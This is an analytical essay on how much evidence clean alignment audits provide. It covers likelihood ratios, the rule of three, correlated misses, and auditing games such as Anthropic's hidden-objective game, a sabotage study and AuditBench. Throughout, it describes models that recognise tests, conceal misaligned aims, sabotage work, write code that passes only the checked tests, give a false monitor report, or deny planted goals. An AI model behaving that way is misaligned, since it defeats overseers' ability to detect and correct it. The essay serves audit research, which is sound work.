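*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava with or without the guardrails. A second relies on them to find its way and fails when they are missing. A third tries to take as few steps as possible, and risks a shortcut through the lava wherever guardrails are sparse. All three follow the safe path in the tests, so we can't tell which one we have from any number of clean crossings. The second agent has no hidden aim, so an audit can be uninformative about ordinary fragility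 as well as deception.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a general version. An audit covers a limited set of situations, and a model may respond to cues that distinguish tests from real use. Two hypotheses about the model can therefore agree on what it would do in every audited situation but disagree elsewhere. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's moves and the model's replies in it. The two hypotheses agree on the probability of each reply, so they also agree on the probability of each transcript, and no method of scoring the transcripts can separate them.

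The proof is simple because its main assumption is that such a pair of hypotheses exists. Some such pair exists for any finite test. A bridge that has carried every lorry so far might collapse under the next one, but we don't usually conclude that load tests are worthless. The theorem doesn't determine how much prior probability the surviving bad hypotheses deserve, which is what matters. Santos-Grueiro says that the result is conditional and that behavioural tests are still informative, since they can find failures and eliminate other hypotheses. He showed that a language model can behave this way by fine-tuning a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

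A second result in the same paper is more useful to someone designing an audit. A model can treat tests and real use differently only if something in its surroundings tells them apart. Let I be the information those cues carry, measured in bits, where 1 bit would settle the matter and 0 would leave the model guessing. If tests and real use are equally likely, then:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

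The left-hand side is the largest gap between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in real use. If the cues carry 0.005 bits, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. More realistic tests therefore limit how much a model can conceal by recognising them. But with a gap of 10 points, a model that needs to act only once could still cause a catastrophe, so the bound is reassuring about catastrophes only if the cues are extremely faint.

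Auditors might also distinguish two models that behave identically in tests by looking inside them, since the models may compute their answers differently. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment rather than behavior specific to tests. Kovařík and colleagues add that an advanced model might also try to mislead interpretability tools, although that may be harder than fooling a standard benchmark.

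### When a clean result is evidence of misalignment

A model that conceals its misalignment might even get clean results more often than an aligned one. Suppose it gets a clean result 95% of the time, while an aligned but clumsy model gets one only 80% of the time because auditors mistake some of its errors for signs of bad intent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, in favor of concealment. If these were the only two possibilities and the prior probability of concealment were 10%, a clean result would raise that probability to 11.7%.

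An aligned model could still be clumsy. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that writes code with a security hole it should have noticed, and it may be hard to tell whether the hole was an honest mistake. Detectors also make mistakes. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a project in which one detector gave a dramatic signal of scheming when there was none, and another gave no signal while a model responded openly to a harmful situation. The researchers discovered both errors only when they read the transcripts by hand.

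It is less clear why a concealing model would make fewer mistakes than an aligned one, since it is presumably clumsy too. To make fewer, it would have to take more care in tests, perhaps because it had worked out what the auditors were looking for. Ratios slightly below 1 are therefore probably more common than ratios above 1. Getting better at recognising honest mistakes would help auditors only a little. Even if they cleared every aligned model, the ratio in this example would fall only from 1.19 to 0.95.

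When we include open misalignment, a clean result can lower the total probability of misalignment and still raise the probability of concealed misalignment. If we keep the priors in the table but change the clean rates to 80% for aligned models and 95% for concealing ones, a clean result lowers the total from 10% to 5.4% and raises the probability of concealed misalignment from 4% to 5%.

*Smoke without fire is scary*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a similar case, in which a laboratory tests models of increasing size for the abilities that deception requires and finds that the largest models score worse than medium-sized ones. Abilities rarely decline as models grow, so the post treats the decline as a sign that the largest models are hiding something. One commenter raised the point behind Yudkowsky's proof, that seeing deception and not seeing it can't both be evidence of deception.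 Another replied that a model might be honest, partly effective at deception, or very good at it, and that seeing no deception rules out only the partly effective kind.

Suppose a model has an 80% prior probability of being honest, a 10% probability of being a partly effective deceiver and a 10% probability of being a very good one. Suppose also that partly effective deceivers always show signs of deception and the other two kinds of model never do. If an audit finds no signs, the probability of a very good deceiver rises from 10% to 11.1%, but the total probability of deception falls from 20% to 11.1%. The objection is therefore right that deception becomes less probable overall, and the reply is right that one kind of deception becomes more probable.

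The post's own argument doesn't depend on this, because a low score on a test of ability is different from an absence of misbehaviour. We expect a large honest model to score well if it tries. A low score may therefore be more likely if the model is hiding its ability, which would give a likelihood ratio above 1. The post allows another explanation, that some alignment problems get easier as models grow. It also warns that a deceptive model could anticipate the test and let its scores level off instead of falling.

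More generally, a spotless record can be suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows that further favourable observations can lower our confidence in a claim once we allow for a systematic failure in how we obtained them. If an aligned model of a certain type makes an alarming mistake in 1 run out of 200, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without one. Auditors who see no mistakes should consider whether the model recognised the tests and check whether the judge was working.

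### Concealment takes ability as well as motive

But a model can't conceal its misalignment just by wanting to. Besides misalignment itself, Kovařík and colleagues list strategic reasoning and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) as prerequisites for scheming. A misaligned model that lacks either ability would probably try to conceal its aims and fail.

In the first example, 40 models would try to conceal their misalignment. Suppose evidence about their abilities suggests that only ten of them could do it. Nine of those ten pass the audit. The audit catches the other 30 as readily as it catches openly misaligned models, so only one or two of them pass. The probability of misalignment after a clean result is then 1.6% rather than 4.4%. This drop comes entirely from the evidence about ability, since the audit and the assumed number of misaligned models are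 unchanged. Developers offer evidence of this kind in their risk reports, and it can matter more than adding more audit scenarios.

A model might also hide its ability to conceal things. *Smoke without fire is scary* suggests starting with models too small to manage that. If deception develops as models grow, some intermediate-sized model should try to hide its abilities and do it badly. Finding no such model would be good evidence against deception in the larger ones. This works only if the developer tests enough sizes to include that intermediate one, and it is less reliable if ability jumps between generations.

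Training can also change the miss rate without changing a model's aims. Redwood Research points out that if a developer has trained a model on inputs like those in the audit, a scheming model may have learned to recognise such inputs or be more cautious around them. Its good behaviour in the audit is then weaker evidence of alignment.

Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* proposes a way to separate motive from ability. The developer would distill the suspected model, which means training a student model on its outputs. The hope is that the student would acquire its teacher's misalignment but not its skill at fooling audits, so that auditors could catch the student. If this worked, a clean result for the student would be evidence that the teacher is aligned. That evidence would be weak if misalignment often failed to transfer, since the student of a misaligned teacher would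 then often come out clean as well. Researchers would have to measure how often transfer fails before they could quantify the strength of the evidence.

### Inferring a model's objective from its behaviour

Auditors can ask which objective would best explain the behaviour they see, instead of looking for bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores a system's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that could have produced the observed actions.

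This approach faces the same identification problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), we often don't need to know which function is correct, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. But for an alignment audit, the application includes untested situations, where the plausible functions may lead to different outcomes.

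In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Bou, Patel and colleagues try to measure and reduce the ambiguity. In their main experiment, they trained language models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to the original and retrained versions of each model and collected continuations of about 20 words or word fragments. The task was to recover the retrained version's objective from these pairs of continuations.

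The method represents each continuation as a list of numbers, its features, taken from the language model itself. A candidate objective is a set of weights, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum. The larger the difference in reward between the two continuations in a pair, the more probable it is that the retrained model would prefer the higher-scoring one:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (reward of first − reward of second)))

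Here α is a fixed number that sets how sharply preferences follow rewards. The researchers start with a broad prior over the weights and update it on the pairs, which gives a distribution over possible objectives rather than a single best guess. They split the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next. To track the ambiguity, they calculate the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which falls as the volume of plausible weight settings shrinks.

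The models were small by current standards, ranging from 70 million parameters (a version of Pythia) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B). On Llama-3.2-1B, a single round gave a log-determinant of −196 and the five-round procedure gave −897. Accuracy at telling which of two continuations came from the retrained model barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. In a second task, on helpfulness, accuracy was 72.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

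Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, the drop in the log-determinant amounts to a typical reduction of about 16% in the uncertainty about each weight, which is less dramatic than the overall reduction in ambiguity that Bou and colleagues describe. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer whether the data arrived together or in five parts, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the method's approximations, not from updating in rounds.

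Two other results are better evidence that the method learned something useful. The researchers retrained the original model on the inferred objectives. With the objective from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing incoherent fragments, but objectives from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. They also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. Using uncertainty about the reward, they achieved a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a standard toxicity score, they did barely better than chance.

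None of this would separate an aligned model from one that conceals its misalignment. If every pair comes from a setting where someone may be checking, the objectives "avoid toxic language" and "avoid toxic language when someone may be checking" predict the same continuations, and more pairs from that setting won't help. The second objective isn't among the candidates in this experiment, because the reward depends only on the text of the continuation, not on the circumstances in which the model wrote it. The method in effect gives that objective a prior of zero, so the distribution can become very narrow without including it.

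## What more trials and more tests add

An auditor can get stronger evidence by running more trials of the same test or by adding different tests. More trials help most when a fault is fairly rare and appears at random. They help much less when the fault is extremely rare, and not at all when the test can't reveal it.

### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves at random in a share p of conversations. It gets through one conversation without misbehaving with probability 1 − p, and through m independent conversations with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that it misbehaves at least once is therefore:

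1 − (1 − p)^m

The table applies this to 2,100 transcripts, about the number in one published audit experiment, and to 700.

| True rate of misbehaviour | Chance of at least one instance in 2,100 transcripts | Chance in 700 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 7% |

These are also the chances of detection if the judge recognises every instance. If it recognises only half, the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 behaviour in 2,100 transcripts falls from 88% to 65%.

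If a sound model never shows the behaviour, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a faulty model shows it in any one transcript and m is the number of transcripts. With a prior of 10%, 2,100 clean transcripts lower the probability of a fault that appears in 1 in 1,000 transcripts to 1.3%, but they lower the probability of a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000 only to 8.3%.

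Auditors often don't know which rate to worry about, so they may prefer to ask which rates a clean run makes implausible. If we set (1 − p)^m equal to 5% and solve for p, we get roughly 3/m, which is known as the "rule of three". For 2,100 clean transcripts, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.14%. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

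If the true rate were 0.14%, the auditors would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below 0.14% has passed with a severity of 95%, but the probability of that claim still depends on the prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A new contrast agent, a drug that radiologists give patients before a scan, has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, Winkler and colleagues obtain a 95% upper bound of 0.11%. An auditor with good reason to expect very little misbehaviour could also go well below 0.14%, but much of the reassurance would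 come from that reason and not from the transcripts.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their average estimate of that rate. Auditors who assume a high false-alarm rate to be cautious would likewise take a real alarm less seriously than they should.

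### Repeats and new scenarios

The 2,100 transcripts might come from 700 scenarios, each run three times. How much the repeats add depends on where the randomness comes from. If a scenario either always triggers the misbehaviour or never does, the second and third runs add nothing, and the bound is 3/700, or 0.43%. If the model misbehaves at the same low rate in every scenario, a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and the bound of 0.14% still holds.

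Repeating a test can reveal much more than running it once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge that classified the answers. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, but Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge made such mistakes less often.

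Testing new wordings can also reveal harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the most effective paraphrase. An auditor who repeated the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

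Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 samples are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of those 50 answers. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be likely to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

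### From the audit to real use

A behaviour too rare to appear in an audit can still occur many times after release. At a rate of 0.14%, a million conversations would contain about 1,400 instances, and at 0.43% about 4,300. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from 2,100 transcripts 81% of the time, but would occur about 100,000 times in a billion queries.

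These projections assume that the audit's prompts are typical of real use, but auditors usually choose prompts that are likely to provoke misbehaviour. If s is the share of real prompts that resemble the audit's, then:

rate in use = s × (rate on prompts like the audit's) + (1 − s) × (rate on all other prompts)

A clean audit bounds the rate of misbehaviour only on prompts like its own. The simple reading applies that bound, here 0.14%, to all real use. This is far too pessimistic if prompts like the audit's make up only 1 in 10,000 of those in real use and the model behaves well on all the others, because the bound on the rate in use is then 0.000014%. But if the auditors overlooked a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of real use and triggers misbehaviour half the time, the rate in use is 0.5%, more than three times the simple reading's bound.

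Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deliberately searching for bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared selected prompts that had caused earlier OpenAI models to misbehave with typical prompts, taken from a random sample of past conversations that the new model continued. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, results on the selected prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Results on the random sample predicted it 92% of the time.

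That method also has limits. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It predicted that one form of cheating, "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%, which is what the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also objects that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough.

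### Forecasting from near misses

An audit that records only whether a model misbehaved doesn't measure how close it came. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

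They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that the scores at the top should roughly follow a straight line:

log(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to rarer queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the −log p of the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. The factor is then two-thirds, so the forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

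In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways.

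A second experiment was closer to an alignment audit. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In cases where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended setting.

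Near misses can still distinguish two clean audits. If the worst query in one audit had a 30% chance of producing misbehaviour and the worst in another had a 0.1% chance, a developer should expect more trouble from the first model. However, the forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use, and the researchers checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. A model that deliberately kept its misbehaviour rare might also leave no near misses to extrapolate from.

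### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not establish such a low rate for complex software.

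They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is constant and we start with no opinion about that rate, the chance that it runs for at least another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so to have even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, we would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine. The equivalent calculation for an audit starts by treating every misbehaviour rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 2,100 clean transcripts, the next 2,100 have a 50% chance of all being clean, but the next million have only about a 1 in 480 chance.

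Winkler and colleagues would object that this prior is unrealistic, since it gives a 50% chance that the model misbehaves more often than not. A more sensible prior gives better odds. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about how to represent ignorance, but think no reasonable choice of prior would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, someone wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

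A developer might base such a belief on its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the new product is relevantly similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They thought that combining a good record with a long clean test would give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

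Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought it was basically right. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment worked and whether the method of judging the program's outputs was reliable. Alignment audits seem to be in a similar position, because simulated conversations are easy to run in large numbers, but running more of them doesn't make the judge more reliable.

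### Why we can't simply multiply clean tests

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same models, the combined miss rate is higher, so a few mediocre tests may not add up to an excellent audit.

But suppose 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a cause that affects both tests, such as models recognising that they are being tested. Both tests then miss the same 15% of misaligned models. Each test also independently misses 5.9% of the other 85%, which brings its total miss rate to 20%. The chance that both tests miss a misaligned model is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059², or 15.3%.

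The table gives the probability of misalignment after every test comes back clean, assuming a prior of 10% and no false alarms.

| Number of clean tests | Joint miss rate if independent | Probability of misalignment | Joint miss rate with the shared cause | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.44% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.09% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
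| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.000001% | 15.0% | 1.6% |

With the shared cause, the last eight of ten clean tests hardly change the probability of misalignment. Someone who assumed the tests were independent would think the ten had nearly ruled it out.

Tests can be dependent even if their designers never communicate. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with backup software, where separate teams write versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail on the same input. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. In an audit, some misaligned models are harder to catch than others. If d is the chance that a test misses a given model, and two tests find the same models difficult, then:

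chance that both miss = (average of d)² + variance of d

In the example, the average is 20% and its square is 4%. The variance adds another 11.3 percentage points. Simple multiplication would be correct only if every misaligned model were equally hard to catch, because the variance would then be zero.

A second test can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using several versions of a program can make a system more reliable than using one. For an audit, the best second test may be a fairly poor one that fails for different reasons. Suppose a second test misses half of all misaligned models, but its misses are independent of the original test's. Using both lowers the joint miss rate to 10%, while adding nine more tests that share the original's main weakness would leave it at 15%.

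### The gap between audited and true alignment

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 preprint, gives a formula for how far an imperfect audit can overstate alignment. It defines alignment as the share of a model's failures that its developer has found and corrected. Observed alignment counts only failures that the usual evaluation detects, so it is 100% once the developer has corrected all of those. Audited alignment also counts failures that an audit uncovers. True alignment counts every failure, found or not.

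If there are C corrected failures and U hidden ones, and the audit finds a share p of the hidden ones, then:

audited alignment − true alignment = (1 − p) × C × U / [(C + pU) × (C + U)]

With 90 corrected failures, 10 hidden ones and a p of 20%, observed alignment is 100%, audited alignment is 97.8% and true alignment is 90%. If p were 80%, audited alignment would be 91.8%, and the gap between audited and true alignment would shrink from 7.8 points to 1.8.

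Defined this way, true alignment is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. If the model had another 900 minor failures and the developer corrected them all, true alignment would rise to 99%, although the same ten failures would still be hidden.

The preprint proves that audited alignment is never lower than true alignment, provided the audit raises no false alarms and adds what it finds to the failures already known. An audit that instead estimates a success rate from a sample can understate true alignment, for example by sampling the hardest cases. The steep fall in true alignment in the preprint's toy model also depends on the assumption that undetected failures grow fastest as models get larger. The preprint doesn't claim that this is true of current frontier models.

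The preprint's model also assumes that the audit finds each hidden failure independently. With ten hidden failures and a 20% chance of finding each one (p), the chance of finding none is 0.8^10, or 11%. But if all ten had a common cause and the audit found either all of them or none, the chance of a clean result would be 80%. The audit would find two failures on average in both cases, so knowing p isn't enough to calculate the weight of a clean result. The preprint also warns that planted failures, which it recommends for estimating p, may be easier to find than natural ones.

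## Experiments with planted misbehaviour: how often audits detect it

To measure how often an audit detects faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves. A model with a planted fault is called a model organism. In an auditing game, auditors try to find the planted fault without knowing what it is.

A game also needs sound models as controls. An auditor who calls every model misaligned will catch every faulty one, and his error will show only when he audits a sound model. Without controls, we can estimate the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

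Audits can raise false alarms very often. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read models' answers to a prompt that forbade them to deny having a goal. Three answers were often enough for it to describe a planted fault. For one group of faulty models, its description was at least partly right 78% of the time. But when it read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted fault, it correctly concluded only 8% of the time that there was no hidden quirk. For a control model that had learned from a benign teacher, the figure was 18%. The auditor usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which nobody had planted. An experienced auditor might discount such a vague finding. If the findings are taken at face value, though, a pass rate of 18% means that a clean result favours alignment only if the audit misses fewer than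 18% of faulty models.

### Three of four teams found a hidden objective

In its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a list of 52 invented errors in reward models, the AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It then exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

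Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. After an open-ended search, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors, which took the best team one researcher and 90 minutes. The fourth team, which wasn't allowed to see the training data, failed.

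We can't treat three out of four as a detection power of 75%. The game had no controls, and the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so we can't tell how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none. A team that only became suspicious, say after noticing chocolate in a sushi recipe, would also have lost the game, although in a real audit that suspicion might have delayed a release. All four teams studied the same model, so we learn little about how detection varies between faults.

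Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. Still, the game gives some reason to think that access matters, and outside auditors who never see a model's training data are in much the same position as the team that failed.

### Three saboteurs and two controls

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and to behave normally on other work. The saboteurs were overt, meaning nobody trained them to evade an audit. The study also included two control models, which had extra training but none that encouraged sabotage.

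An auditing agent, run with the same settings used before a real release, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He gave the saboteurs a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic and the controls a less than 50% chance of being saboteurs.

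The agent would have done much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, the one with the most blatant training. The scores and summaries for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the evidence against the other two. The agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, probably because all five models, including the controls, misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do.

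Averaging can hide sabotage. For example, a model might commit clear sabotage in 20 of 2,100 transcripts, scoring 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour in each, and average 2 on the rest. Its overall average would be 2.07, which looks better than the 2.3 of a harmless but erratic model. But anyone who reads the transcripts in order from the highest score will find the 20 incriminating ones almost at once.

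Bowman worked in roughly this way, going through transcripts with high scores for misaligned or bizarre behaviour. Reading only the worst transcripts can mislead, because sound models also occasionally produce an alarming one. One of the controls, asked to act as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for further examples of clear sabotage, found none he could substantiate, and left the model below 50%. Treutlein and colleagues note that someone would have followed up such red flags in a real audit. The count of no false alarms therefore depends on the threshold he chose.

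### How much five correct answers are worth

Taken literally, three saboteurs caught out of three means a miss rate of zero, which would make a clean result proof that a model isn't an overt saboteur. Three models can't support that. A more reasonable estimate treats every possible rate as equally likely before the game, as Littlewood and Strigini did for software. If auditors flag k models out of n, the expected rate is then:

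(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives an expected power of 4/5 for the saboteurs and an expected false-alarm rate of 1/4 for the controls. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, which lowers a 10% probability of overt sabotage to 2.9%. If we assume that the agent alone would have flagged one saboteur and neither control, its ratio is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8, and the 10% falls only to 8.2%, so on these estimates most of the reduction came from one person's two hours of reading.

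The estimates are very rough. An audit with a power of 37% would still catch all three saboteurs 5% of the time, so 37% is the 95% lower bound on power. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. If both figures were right, a clean result would be evidence of sabotage. Hardly anyone will believe that Anthropic's audit is that bad, but their reasons have to come from outside the game.

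Larger games would narrow the range. If auditors had caught 30 saboteurs out of 30 and flagged none of 20 controls, the estimated ratio would be 0.033 rather than 0.27. Even auditors who never miss need to catch 14 faulty models to raise the lower bound on power to 80%, 59 to raise it to 95%, and 299 to raise it to 99%. Nobody has run a game anywhere near large enough to demonstrate the power of about 99% that a fall from 10% to 0.1% requires.

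### AuditBench and the use of tools

Games with human auditors are slow, and the same people can't play twice once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 faulty models to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything Anthropic's researchers show it.

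The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training the model either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, the tougher of which explicitly penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each configuration and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any of the ten guesses captured the planted behaviour. The table gives success rates for some of the configurations.

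| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text outside the chat format), with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the investigator writes the start of the model's reply), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
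| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These averages conceal large differences between models, even though the same 14 behaviours were planted in each group. When the planted behaviour came from documents and the secrecy training was mild, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across the tools. When the behaviour came from conversations and the secrecy training was tough, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool raised its success by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested an audit only on the easier models would have badly overestimated how often it would succeed on the harder ones.

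Several tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Two of their three explanations are that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool and sometimes was distracted by it. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the investigator found models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but it found the planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it relied on chat alone.

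The third explanation is that recognising the right hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. A tool that reads a model's internal features gave the investigator a good clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for the cheating.

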